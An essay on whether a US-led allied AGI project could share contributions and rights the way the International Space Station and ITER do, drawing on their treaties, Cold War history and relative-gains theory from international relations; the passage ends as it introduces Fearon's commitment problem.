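# Why AGI differs from the International Space Station and ITER as a project for states to share by contribution

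## What is contribution-based sharing, and why is it proposed for AGI?

In contribution-based sharing, several states carry out a project together, and each state's rights in it depend on the money, parts, people or materials it puts in. The International Space Station works this way, with the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries supplying its parts in return for agreed rights to use it. So does ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven members (the European Union counts as one) are building in France. Since 2023, several writers have taken these projects as models for a joint effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as skilled people. In the version that concerns allies of the United States, the United States would be the leader, meaning that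 it would host and control most of the project. Its allies would be partners, contributing money, chips, electricity or researchers in return for rights in whatever the project produced.

The main objection to this plan is that the International Space Station and ITER were unusually easy to share. Neither was likely to give its members much military power, so a government lost little by letting others in. AGI might let one state dominate all the others, and a state that expects to gain that power has a reason not to share it, however much its allies offer to pay.

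### How the two projects turn contributions into rights

Space Station partners contribute mostly hardware and services. Their governments' 1998 agreement, a schedule to Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), lets a partner that supplies a laboratory keep the use of it, except for a fixed share that goes to the partners whose equipment keeps the station running. NASA and the European Space Agency's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) gives the percentages. Europe kept the use of 51% of the laboratory it built. NASA received 46.7% in return for infrastructure and for managing the whole programme, and Canada, which built no laboratory, received 2.3% for supplying robotic equipment. Japan accepted the same split for its own laboratory, while NASA kept 97.7% of the American one and Russia kept all of its own. Out of a planned crew of seven, Russia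 had the working time of three people and the other partners pooled the time of four. After maintenance, the remaining time in the pool went 76.6% to the United States, 12.8% to Japan, 8.3% to Europe and 2.3% to Canada. These four divided the electrical power for experiments in the same proportions, and any partner could barter or sell part of its allocation.

In ITER, by contrast, every member has access to all the scientific results and intellectual property, whatever the size of its contribution. By ITER's own account, Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States bear 9.1% each. Members deliver about nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings rather than cash. Each member's own agency orders these directly from industry, and the work prepares firms and laboratories at home for the fusion reactors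 that might follow. The American project office, US ITER, summarizes the arrangement in the title *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science*. A member that invents something in the course of the work owns the invention, but the annex on intellectual property in ITER's founding agreement requires the member to license it to the others on equal terms and without royalties. As ITER explains the rules, these free licences cover publicly sponsored fusion research. ITER's *Article 10 Information and Intellectual Property* also requires the ITER Organization, which runs the project, to ensure that scientific results are published or made widely available after a reasonable delay.

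The two projects use different formulas because they share different kinds of goods. An hour of an astronaut's time can go to only one experiment, so the Station's partners had to divide crew time by percentage. A measurement from a fusion reactor is as useful to seven members as to one, so ITER's members could treat the contribution as an entry fee. Europe pays five times as much as Korea for access to the same data.

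An AGI project would produce goods of both sorts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes computing hardware, which is physical and can be withheld by a supplier, from data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to pass around. Partners could divide time on a computing cluster much as the Station's partners divide crew time. The trained model is closer to an ITER result, because anyone who holds its weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them like any other file.

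### Why a file that costs nothing to copy may be hard to share

Economists call a good non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less for others, as with a recipe but not a cake. If AGI were entirely non-rival, the case for sharing it would be similar to the case for sharing fusion data. A drug that AGI helped discover, for example, would help American patients just as much if Japanese patients also took it.

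Some goods, though, have positional value, which comes from having more of something than others have. A student who gets hold of tomorrow's exam questions can send them to the whole class and still keep her own copy, but she will lose her advantage. The leaked paper is both non-rival and positional. The objection to sharing AGI is that model weights may resemble the exam paper more than the recipe, at least where they help a state design weapons or break into an enemy's networks. A general system complicates this, because the same weights would support both drug discovery and weapons design.

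At the extreme, positional value becomes a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all others and to keep that position. A supermarket chain has a local version of this if it can sell below cost until every other shop in town closes, and can then do the same to any newcomer. The lead must be lasting as well as large, because one that rivals can close in a year or two is worth much less.

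How much AI would have to be able to do before any of this applied is debatable. With AGI, for example, an employer could use software to fill any desk job, from bookkeeping to bridge design. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, quote the AI company OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers most work, rather than essentially all as in the definition used here, but it requires the systems to outperform people, not just match them.

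### From "CERN for AI" to an allied project

The analogy was first used for a more modest purpose. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched four bodies that governments might set up, and used ITER and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as models for just one of them, a joint project on AI safety research. Members would publish what they learned about safety. To give states a reason to join, members could collectively own commercially valuable discoveries or receive them under affordable licences. The paper described a separate body for spreading access to the most capable models, with vaccine funds and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank as precedents. It also noted that systems powerful enough to be worth distributing might be dangerous to distribute.

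Hausenloy and colleagues went much further later that year. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban training runs above a set amount of computing everywhere else. They cited CERN and ITER mainly as evidence that a single site can hold equipment that nobody else can replicate. They proposed distributing the benefits equitably among all signatories, arguing that sharing a scientific finding with one more country costs almost nothing. A state's membership would therefore depend more on signing and enforcing the ban than on what it paid in. They did not address whether governments could be persuaded to agree.

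In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues cited CERN, the Space Station and ITER as models for a joint AI "megaproject". They reasoned that particle accelerators and space stations had become too expensive for universities and even some countries, which then pooled their funds, and that the computing clusters for frontier models (the most capable of their time) seemed to be becoming too expensive as well. They described two ways to share the result. The project could keep the model and let users in member countries send it requests over the internet, or it could transfer the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which they thought extremely hard to do securely. They found it encouraging that all three precedents involved cooperation between geopolitical rivals, and hoped that states could build trust by raising their investments in steps. But they warned that an oppressive government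 might capture a central project, and they doubted that existing proposals had satisfactorily resolved who would govern it.

Miles Brundage, one of their co-authors, has argued for a pooled civilian project on different grounds. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he reasons that AI beyond human level would expose everyone to risk, so everyone deserves some of the benefit as compensation. Under this fairness argument, even a country that contributed nothing would be entitled to a share.

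Another co-author, Haydn Belfield, proposed a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" to train frontier models on the path to AGI (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025). The partners would be Britain, members of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, together with the leading chip, cloud and AI companies. They would begin with a pilot model, pay for a larger cluster after each successful stage, and eventually merge their separate frontier projects into the joint one.

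Belfield compared this plan with leaving AGI to private companies and with a purely national project. He ranked the three on seven criteria:

| Project | Best on | Second on | Worst on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led allied | legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resistance to misuse | security against theft | feasibility |
| National | security against theft | legitimacy, safety, feasibility | avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resistance to misuse |
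| Private | feasibility | avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resistance to misuse | legitimacy, security against theft, safety |

The ranks are his own judgement, and he presents them as a contribution to a debate he does not expect to settle. The allied plan ranks first on five criteria but last on feasibility. An allied project that governments will not agree to set up cannot deliver the legitimacy or safety that earned it those first places, so feasibility is more a condition on the other six criteria than a seventh criterion.

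Belfield argues that including allies would benefit the United States in three ways. The first is money. He put the cost of a frontier training run in 2024 at $10 million to $100 million, expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if trends held, and estimated that the cluster for a run typically costs about ten times as much as the run. Allies could cover part of that cost. The second is access to things the United States lacks, above all the advanced chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and the chipmaking machines that ASML makes in the Netherlands. He calls the third structural. A project shared by several governments would have a clearer lead and so less need to rush, would have to explain its decisions to more people, and would frighten an adversary less, since a president could not easily persuade allies to join a secret first strike. Money looks like the weakest reason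 to include allies in particular. Belfield himself allows that the largest companies might find hundreds of billions of dollars if they were willing to bet everything on AI, whereas no amount of American investment could quickly replace a Dutch supplier.

He also sees two disadvantages. Allies would want a say in decisions and a share of access and benefits, and they would add to the risk of espionage. He cites Klaus Fuchs, the physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets of the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. To address this risk, he proposes keeping all the clusters in the United States, under American guard.

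Belfield acknowledges a "serious disanalogy" between AI and the three science projects: CERN, ITER and the Space Station lack significant dual-use implications, meaning uses that are both civilian and military. He concludes that the project must exclude China, but not that it must exclude allies, and he turns to the F-35 fighter aircraft and, more briefly, the satellite organisation Intelsat as closer precedents for sharing among friends. Yet AGI's positional value also matters among allies, since a state with a decisive advantage would have it over Japan and France as well as over China. Belfield comes close to conceding this when he notes that the American government "may simply not want to share any access" with anyone. He replies that such a government would have to manage alone, at greater expense and with more difficulty. Whether the leader has reason to share therefore depends on how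 much the allies' contributions are worth to it compared with sole possession.

### Use, income and control

The philosopher William MacAskill published another design of this kind in 2026, after Belfield's. Such designs are easier to compare if we separate three things that allies could share, each of which can be held by different parties: use, income and control. In an AGI project, use means being able to run the models, and income means a part of the money they earn. Control means deciding which models the project trains, when it releases them, and who may use them for what, including in war.

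The leader gives up least by sharing use, provided that the model stays on the leader's computers. The United States could ration an ally's requests, watch for dangerous ones, keep its newest model for itself and cut the connection in a crisis. The leader gives up more by sharing income, since partners can spend the money on armies and rival laboratories, but paying a dividend leaves the capability with the leader. The objection is strongest against sharing control, because a decisive advantage is valuable for letting its holder act without anyone's permission, and a partner with a veto could prevent that.

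Transferring a model's weights blurs the line between access and control. Sastry and colleagues list it as a way to give access, but a government that has the weights and enough chips can run the model without anyone's permission, which is a large part of control. Belfield therefore proposes that inspectors monitor the licensed organisations, much as they monitor power stations that receive enriched uranium.

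Belfield's own plan offers allies use of the model, some income and very little control. He considers consensus, majority voting and votes in proportion to funding, but expects the United States to reject all of them for fear of gridlock or of losing a vote. The United States would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could complain or leave. NASA also leads the Space Station partnership, but it has less power over its partners. Its representative chairs the coordinating board and may decide technical questions when the partners fail to agree, while political disagreements go to consultation. Under the terms that NASA and ESA signed, the board's decisions cannot alter the partners' specific rights, and a partner that disputes a decision may decline to carry it out on its own modules while consultations continue. Europe also owns its laboratory and has jurisdiction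 over it. An ally that left Belfield's partnership could withhold its next contribution, but the cluster it had helped to pay for would still be on American soil, with the model inside, and the ally could use that model only as long as the United States chose to honour its right to do so.

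## Why could governments share the Space Station and ITER?

The usual explanation is that both projects produced goods, chiefly knowledge, that were non-rival and had little military use. One member's use left no less for the others, and sharing did not arm a competitor. A post about AI in the newsletter axrlab (2026) makes a version of this argument, saying that governments could set up CERN largely because it was not meant to make anything a country could use immediately, and that ITER is an even better example of such cooperation.

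The point about military use fits the history of the Space Station and ITER fairly well, but the point about non-rival goods does not. The Station's partners shared many things that only one of them could use at a time, and they held back designs they could have copied for free.

### A station the Pentagon did not want

In 1983 the Reagan administration was deciding whether NASA should build a permanently crewed station. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, gave his department's view in a memorandum of 19 August (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Space Station (11/29/1983-11/30/1983)*, 2025). He knew of no national security requirement that only a crewed station could meet, or that a station would do much to help meet, and he said the organization of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. James Beggs, the head of NASA, accepted this in a letter to Weinberger the same day, but suggested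 that the armed forces could use the station to find out what a crewed base in orbit might be good for.

Weinberger had a reason to play down the station's usefulness to his department, because he also wrote that the department was studying space programmes of its own, which might compete with the station for money. Still, a defence secretary who saw a decisive weapon in the station would probably have tried to take it over, whereas Weinberger asked only for a delay.

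The United States decided hastily to bring allies into the space station. *Together in Orbit* (Logsdon, 1998), a history of how the partnership began, recounts that President Reagan approved the station in early December 1983 without settling whether it would be international. On 18 January, a handful of senior officials from NASA, the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA decided to invite other countries, in time for a presidential speech a week later. Nobody formally assessed the risks. The speech explains some of the hurry, but officials who feared giving away a military lead would probably not have decided in one meeting.

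Three years later the Pentagon changed its mind. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for ‘Star Wars’* reported in December 1986 that the Pentagon now thought it might want the station for missile defence research. An unnamed defence official explained in very general terms that the station would be in orbit for thirty years or more and somebody might well find a defence or intelligence use for it in that time. The United States planned to put off the next round of talks until it had a position under which no partner could veto military use.

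That position appeared in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 257* (1987). It told American negotiators to secure the right to use the American parts of the station, and Canada's robotic equipment, for national security without the partners' consent. They also had to ensure that the United States could choose the commander, fly an all-American crew if necessary, make some decisions alone, and keep the station running even if every partner left. In April 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), Weinberger told the Secretary of State that the country must be ready to "go forward alone if the price of cooperation is too high". He was referring to a ban on American military activity or an equal say for the partners in running the station. He was prepared to do without the roughly $3.8 billion that Europe, Japan and Canada planned to spend. In an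 interview for Smithsonian Magazine's *How Cold War Politics Shaped the International Space Station*, Logsdon said that the department had tried to "torpedo" the talks.

This quarrel is the part of the Station's history that most resembles the problem with AGI. The Pentagon had no definite plan for the Station, but the US defence secretary preferred working alone to accepting a veto simply because the Pentagon might want to use it later.

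The partners reached a compromise in their September 1988 agreement, and it remains in the treaty that replaced that agreement, the *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998). The Station and any later additions are civil and "for peaceful purposes", but the partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of that module is peaceful. Europe can therefore refuse a weapons experiment in its own laboratory, even in the share that NASA uses, but not in the American one. A partner cannot use this rule to deny another its share of electrical power or other common resources. American governments have long taken "peaceful" in space law to mean "non-aggressive", which allows much military research, so the United States kept most of the freedom it had asked for.

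The compromise worked because the Station is made of separate modules, each with an owner. Each partner could decide what "peaceful" meant in its own module, so the partners never had to agree on a definition. A trained AI model has no European part where European rules could apply, so partners in an AGI project would have to agree on rules for each kind of use.

### Keeping the know-how apart

While the Pentagon was saying it did not need a space station, it was also blocking exchanges of information about one. In 1982, American companies studying possible uses of the station asked for permission to share information with European companies. NASA argued that the exchanges involved no sensitive technology. According to Logsdon, control of export approvals had just passed to two Pentagon officials known for strictness, Richard Perle and Stephen Bryen, and the department's objections blocked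 the licences. Defence officials evidently saw little use for a finished station themselves but thought others could benefit greatly from the skills needed to build one.

The same worry had come up in the talks on Europe's part in the post-Apollo programme, NASA's plans for the years after the first Moon landings. NASA invited Europe to take part in 1969. Between 1971 and 1973 Europe spent about $20 million on studies of three options, and by 1972 it preferred to build the "tug", a vehicle that would carry satellites from the Space Shuttle up to higher orbits. The United States then withdrew the offer. Logsdon lists several reasons. NASA thought the tug's liquid fuel unsafe and doubted that Europe had all the technology to build it. It judged European industry to be five to ten years behind American industry, and so expected to lose more than it gained from joint development. It did not want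 the Shuttle to depend on foreign parts. The national security agencies also did not want foreigners involved with the secret military satellites that the tug would have carried.

Because so many reasons pointed the same way, it is hard to tell how much the military one counted. *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, a collection of documents, includes excerpts from the weekly notes of George Low, then NASA's deputy administrator. In March 1972 he recorded two arguments from opponents in the White House. They feared passing too much technology to Europe, which Low thought was probably not a valid concern, and "being beholden to the Europeans", who might hold up the programme to get better terms. Neither argument was about secret satellites. Low would have preferred to build everything at home, whatever the diplomats wanted.

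Europe was left with Spacelab, a laboratory that travelled in the Shuttle's cargo bay. The terms were poor. Europe paid for the first one and gave it to NASA, which bought only one more, the minimum it had promised. Development costs rose from about $250 million to almost $1 billion, and by the early 1980s the European Space Agency could not afford the launch fees and experiments needed to use the laboratory it had built. Some senior European officials told Logsdon that they had been "stupid" to accept the terms. Europe was determined to get better terms for the Space Station, and it ended up owning its laboratory and holding a guaranteed share of its use.

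Spacelab taught European engineers how to manage a large, complicated project. They soon applied those skills to Ariane, a European rocket that went on to compete with American ones for commercial launches. NASA had helped to train a competitor even though it had kept the space tug to itself.

For the Station, NASA relied on what its engineers called clean interfaces. Kenneth Pedersen, NASA's head of international affairs, suggested in 1982 that each partner should contribute a separate piece of hardware with as few connections to the rest as possible. A company building a laboratory module has to know the size of the hatch, the voltage of the power supply and the format of the data, but not how the neighbouring module recycles its air. NASA also refused at first to deal directly with foreign companies or to let foreign visitors discuss the station at its engineering centres, because it thought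 leaks were most likely to come from contact between companies.

Article 19 of the *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* puts the same idea into law. Partners normally exchange, without restriction, the data needed to connect modules and keep them safe. A partner may mark detailed design and manufacturing data so that the recipient can use them only for the Station. Partners exchange classified material only if both sides agree, and no partner has to break its own export laws.

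Allies could contribute to an AGI project in much the same way. A country could send chips or electricity and learn nothing about how the model worked. But its share of the results would be harder to separate from the rest, because a copy of the model contains everything the project's research put into it.

### Fusion before and after 1958

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as it does in the sun and in hydrogen bombs. Around 1950, physicists in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to look for a controlled version that could drive a power station, and all three governments made the work secret. They did so partly because fusion was associated with the bomb, and partly because a working reactor might have produced bomb material, which was scarce. The easiest fusion reaction gives off fast neutrons, and neutrons can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium.

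Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, broke the secrecy in 1956 when he gave a lecture at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory, on Soviet fusion experiments. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958, the three countries made almost all of their fusion research public. They had built similar machines and had the same problem with them, as the hot gas kept escaping from the magnetic fields meant to hold it. A fusion reactor and any plutonium it might make were clearly decades away.

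After 1958 a discovery in one country could help all the others. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak had reached much higher temperatures than any Western machine. Western scientists were doubtful, so the following year a British team took its own measuring equipment to Moscow and confirmed the result. American laboratories quickly turned to tokamaks, and ITER is also a tokamak. By sharing its results, the Soviet Union gave up a scientific lead but no military advantage.

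When Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint reactor to Reagan in 1985, fusion research had been open for 27 years, and ITER's founders had few secrets left to share. Governments had relaxed secrecy around fusion when they stopped expecting it to matter soon. Leading American AI companies, by contrast, published most of their methods in the 2010s but keep many secret now that they expect far more from the technology.

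### Magnets and lasers

The 1958 declassification covered magnetic confinement, the method ITER uses. In ITER, magnets will hold a gas far thinner than air for minutes at a time while it fuses. Inertial confinement instead crushes a fuel pellet a few millimetres across so violently that it burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart. Both methods use the same nuclear reaction, and either might one day produce electricity. But they differ greatly in military value, so comparing them is a better test of the usual explanation than looking at either project alone.

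A burning pellet is a miniature version of the fusion stage of a hydrogen bomb. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush the pellet. In a bomb, the X-rays come from a fission explosion. The United States kept much of the research on this X-ray method secret until the early 1990s, more than thirty years after it declassified its magnetic fusion research. The US nuclear weapons agency pays for the facility, largely so that scientists can check their computer models of warheads without test explosions. The military branch of France's atomic energy commission runs a similar laser near Bordeaux.

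Nothing like ITER exists for inertial fusion. European researchers proposed a civilian laser called HiPER in the 2000s, but governments never built it. Cooperation tends to be narrower. American weapons laboratories, for example, work with their counterparts in Britain and France, which already have hydrogen bombs. University scientists can still apply to use the Californian laser, and its operators published the result of December 2022, when a pellet first released more energy (3.15 megajoules) than the lasers had delivered to it (2.05 megajoules). The weapons laboratories publish much of the physics but not the warhead models.

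This is roughly what we would expect if military value discourages sharing, but the projects differ in other ways too. The Californian laser cost about $3.5 billion, which one rich country can afford, while ITER will cost several times as much. Magnetic fusion also looked closer than laser fusion to a working power station when governments were planning ITER. And the laser researchers needed less foreign money because they could draw on a weapons budget, although that is itself a consequence of military value.

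Magnetic fusion still carries some weapons risk. A working reactor would give off neutrons and need tritium, a form of hydrogen that bomb designers also use. To address this risk, Article 20 of ITER's founding agreement, in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), allows members to use the materials, equipment and technology they get from the project only for peaceful purposes. They may not pass them to anyone else for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful use. These limits don't apply to what members developed independently. No member has to transfer anything against its own export laws, and ITER's council, on which every member sits, must agree unanimously on a non-proliferation policy.

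Article 20 sets up no inspectorate of its own and relies on promises, consultation and whatever policy the council adopts. That would be a weak safeguard for a technology that could upset the military balance. Many of ITER's members, however, had little to fear from one another in this respect. In 2006 they included all five nuclear powers recognised by treaty, with Britain and France as part of the European group, and India, which had also tested nuclear bombs. These governments could learn very little that was new about weapons from a tokamak.

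### What decided whether something was shared

We can sort the goods in these cases by whether they are rival and by whether they have clear military value.

| | Little military value | Clear military value |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-rival** | Fusion measurements: published | Sensitive spacecraft designs, computer models of warheads: restricted or withheld |
| **Rival** | Crew time, laboratory space, electrical power: divided by percentage | A tug for secret satellites: withdrawn from the offer to Europe |

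Whether a good was rival affected how governments shared it, but military value had much more to do with whether they shared it at all. The partners divided crew time by formula even though it is rival, and required export licences for spacecraft designs even though they are non-rival. The tug also suggests that military value mattered, though it is a single case with several causes. Commerce mattered as well. In 1987 the White House told its negotiators to protect America's competitive position in space technology along with its security.

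Being non-rival is a drawback for a dangerous good. A leader that falls out with a partner can stop giving it crew time, but cannot take back a design that the partner has already copied. The same would be true of model weights.

### Money, prestige and Russian engineers

The people who ran these projects often give a simpler explanation, that nobody could afford them alone. Mark Uhran, a former NASA official who worked on the Station, gave this explanation to Robinson (2019) in *Science Mega-Project Communities*, a study of CERN, ITER and the Station. The explanation fits ITER quite well. The United States left in the late 1990s, when Congress would no longer pay, and rejoined in 2003 after the other members had designed a smaller and cheaper machine.

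The need to share costs does not explain the early years of the Station. In 1981 NASA's planners made it a ground rule to design the station as if the United States would build all of it, and the 1987 directive still required a station that would work if every partner left. Money became more pressing later. In June 1993, after years of delays and rising costs, the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the programme. Even so, cost explains only why a government looks for partners, since aircraft carriers are expensive too and the United States does not offer its allies a share in running them.

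Prestige and diplomacy probably did more to bring in the first partners. Logsdon describes the American space programme as a tool of foreign policy, meant to show the world that the United States was open, generous and ahead of everyone else. The White House wanted allies to join the Station and the world to recognise it as an American achievement. Beggs made a more calculating argument in 1983, that countries which spent their money on cooperating with the United States would not be spending it on competing. A leading country that cared a great deal about staying ahead might still share for that reason, so long as its partners could otherwise have built something of their own.

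After more than seventy interviews, Robinson attributed much of the projects' survival to funding systems that let members commit themselves while keeping up support at home. When a government contributes parts instead of cash, the work goes to its own companies, and cancelling the project means cancelling their contracts. That seems a good explanation of why governments stayed, but all three of his cases are projects that survived, so we cannot tell from them how often the same arrangement fails.

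Russia's entry is harder to reconcile with the idea that governments share only what has no military importance. The partners invited Russia in December 1993, and it accepted within two weeks. The official reason, in the preamble to the 1998 agreement, was Russia's unmatched experience of long space flights, including operating its own station, Mir. American officials also wanted to stop Russian engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles, which they feared would happen because Russian space companies were struggling to pay their staff after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 the United States was already pressing Russia to stop a sale of rocket engine technology to India. Russia yielded in July, and a place in the Station, along with NASA contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, followed within months.

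The policy had mixed results. According to the American government, Russian organisations were helping Iran with missiles later in the decade, and in 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for that reason. But the policy shows that a technology's military importance can sometimes be a reason to cooperate. It helped that Russia already knew how to build missiles, so the United States was not teaching it to. China, by contrast, has never joined the Station. Since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission, partly for fear of giving away technology. But China did join ITER, signing the founding agreement in 2006 alongside the United States.

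An AGI project for allies would resemble the post-Apollo talks, in which the leader was well ahead and its partners hoped to learn from it, more than the Russian case. Russia and the nuclear powers in ITER already had the capability that might have worried the others, but allies that joined an American AGI project because they could not build AGI themselves would be gaining a new capability.

The Space Station and ITER show that states can share such projects and keep sharing them despite considerable hostility. Russia remained a member of both after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But these two successes cannot show that low military value is enough to make sharing work. The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, had no more military value than CERN, but the United States began it as a national project, looked for foreign money late and found little, and cancelled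 it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. The two successes also cannot show that low military value is necessary, because neither project had high military value. To test that, we would need cases in which allies tried to share something their armed forces badly wanted.

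## Why would a decisive technology be harder to share?

AGI would be easier to share than the Space Station if sharing depended only on how easily a thing can be copied, since nobody can copy an hour of an astronaut's time. *Who's Driving?* (2025) argues that AGI should suit cooperation better than nuclear weapons did. Nuclear agreements only limit harm, whereas states that developed AGI together could all gain from faster and safer progress.

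The price of a copy doesn't measure what a state gives up by sharing AGI, though, because part of AGI's value is positional, meaning that it depends on other states not having it. If a model can find unknown flaws in foreign computer networks, an ally that gets the model will use it to fix the flaws in its own networks, and the leading state will lose the power to break into them. Part of the income from AGI is also positional, because the only seller of its labour can charge far more than one of two sellers can. Almost none of the value of ITER's measurements is positional, but most of AGI's could be, if having the only copy lets a state get what it wants from every other state.

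Running a model also takes computing power, and as with crew time, whatever one state uses is unavailable to the others. Suppose a data centre can run a million copies of an AGI, each doing the work of one skilled person. If the leader lets its allies use a fifth of the centre, it has 800,000 copies left for itself. Two states with identical weights may therefore be far from equal, because the one with ten times the chips can run ten times as many artificial researchers on the next model. A leader that owns most of the chips would lose less by sharing the weights than the ease of copying them suggests, unless the weights leaked from the ally to a rival with large data centres of its own.

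### When a partner's gain counts as a loss

Joseph Grieco offered a way to put numbers on this reluctance in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco was defending realism, a school of thought that starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. In such a world a partner's gains today may become weapons tomorrow. A state might therefore refuse a deal that would make it richer if the deal would make its partner richer still. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains, and Grieco wrote it as

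U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is how much a state values an outcome, V is its own gain, W is the other state's gain, and k is how much weight it gives to the gap between the two gains. A state with a k of zero considers only its own gain. If k is 1, each unit by which the other state comes out ahead cancels one unit of the state's own gain.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied Grieco's formula to a state that would gain 25 from a deal while its partner gained 60. With k at 0.7, the state still barely accepts, since 25 − 0.7 × 35 is 0.5. Lieshout mainly objected that Grieco had left out what the state would have without the deal. A country facing certain destruction by an enemy will take an ally even if the ally gains far more.

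Suppose that the leader of an AGI project would gain 9 by going alone, and its would-be partner nothing. If it shares, the partner's money and chips improve the project, so the leader gains 10 and the partner gains 8. Going alone is worth 9 − k(0 − 9), or 9 + 9k, to the leader, where k is how much it cares about the gap between them. Sharing is worth 10 − k(8 − 10), or 10 + 2k. The leader does better by sharing only if 7k is less than 1, so k must be below 1/7. Sharing makes both states richer and leaves the leader ahead, but even a mild concern about the gap is enough to prevent it, because the leader would be giving up seven units of lead for one unit of gain.

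These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Situation | Leader and partner if the leader goes alone | Leader and partner if they share | Sharing wins if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, partner has no alternative | 9 and 0 | 10 and 8 | 1/7 |
| AGI, partner would otherwise build its own | 9 and 5 | 10 and 8 | 1/2 |
| Science project that the leader can hardly afford | 4 and 0 | 10 and 8 | 3 |

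James Beggs of NASA had the situation in the middle row in mind when he argued for bringing allies into the Space Station. Excluding a partner preserves less of a lead if the partner can build something of its own. In the last row, the leader gains so much from its partner's contribution that only an extreme concern about the gap between them would stop it from sharing.

The formula also treats every unit of lead as equally valuable, which suits trade better than AGI. A decisive strategic advantage is more like a threshold. A leader that could share a lot and still be far enough ahead to get its way would lose very little by sharing. But if sharing took it just below the threshold, it would lose nearly everything that made the lead valuable. Nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is one, so a cautious leader would probably keep more than it needed.

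### Why k might be small between allies

The sum above includes only two states, but the United States has a rival as well as allies. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains hinder cooperation when two states face each other, but found that they matter much less when there are more than two competitors. Two states that cooperate may both pull ahead of a third, so a state that refuses a deal to stay ahead of an ally can fall behind a rival.

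Suppose there is also a rival that gains 6 whether or not the leader shares, and the leader's k towards it is 0.5. Sharing increases the leader's lead over the rival from 3 to 4, so the leader can accept sharing as long as its k towards the partner is below about 0.21, up from 0.14. If the partner also helps to hold the rival back, so that it gains only 4, the limit rises to about 0.36. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests a similar bargain, in which the United States would offer protection and money to states such as Taiwan in return for critical inputs and stricter export controls against competitors. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* counts a potentially larger lead over competitors among the advantages of pooling resources across countries.

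Snidal's argument holds only if the rival stays outside the cooperation. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a research project summary, describes the result as applying to two states that cooperate while others do not take part. If China obtained the allies' copy of the weights, the leader would have shared with its allies without gaining any advantage over its rival.

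A deeper reply is that k can come from the constraints states face, especially whether force is usable, even if states don't care about gaps for their own sake. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) shows this with a simple game. If the losses from war would be far too great for anyone to consider it, a partner cannot turn its extra gains into conquest, so a state has little reason to mind them. If those losses become small, a state with the same wishes will start to mind. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist for students, concludes that how much a state cares about relative gains should be explained rather than assumed.

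On this view, k should be close to zero between the United States and Canada or Japan, since none of them expects to fight the others. It may even be negative. In *Power Politics and International Trade*, Gowa and Mansfield (1993) note that trade affects security because a country that grows richer can afford a stronger army. This makes its trading partner less secure if the two are enemies and more secure if they are allies. Gowa and Mansfield therefore conclude that free trade is more likely within alliances than across them. If k is −0.1 in the original example, going alone is worth 8.1 to the leader and sharing is worth 9.8.

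Grieco disagreed, and Lieshout quotes him as holding that k is above zero even between allies. The evidence from trade does not settle the matter. Long (2003) notes in *Defense Pacts and International Trade* that earlier studies had inconsistent findings on whether alliances increase trade at all. Trade is also a fairly weak test, because slightly better trade terms have never let a country dominate the world. The stakes were much higher with nuclear weapons, and the United States shut Britain out of its weapons work after 1945 even though the two had just fought a war as allies.

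Powell's argument can also count against sharing AGI. If k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, is low among allies because force between them is unthinkable, a technology that made coercion easy and safe could raise k. Even so, the United States has little to fear from a Canada with AGI, at least while it has AGI of its own. Grieco described a defensive concern about what a partner might later do with its gains, which is a fairly weak reason for close allies not to share. The harder problem is for the leader to make a promise that its allies can believe.

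### Deals that both sides want and cannot make

War is expensive, so two states should in principle always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now to keep it.

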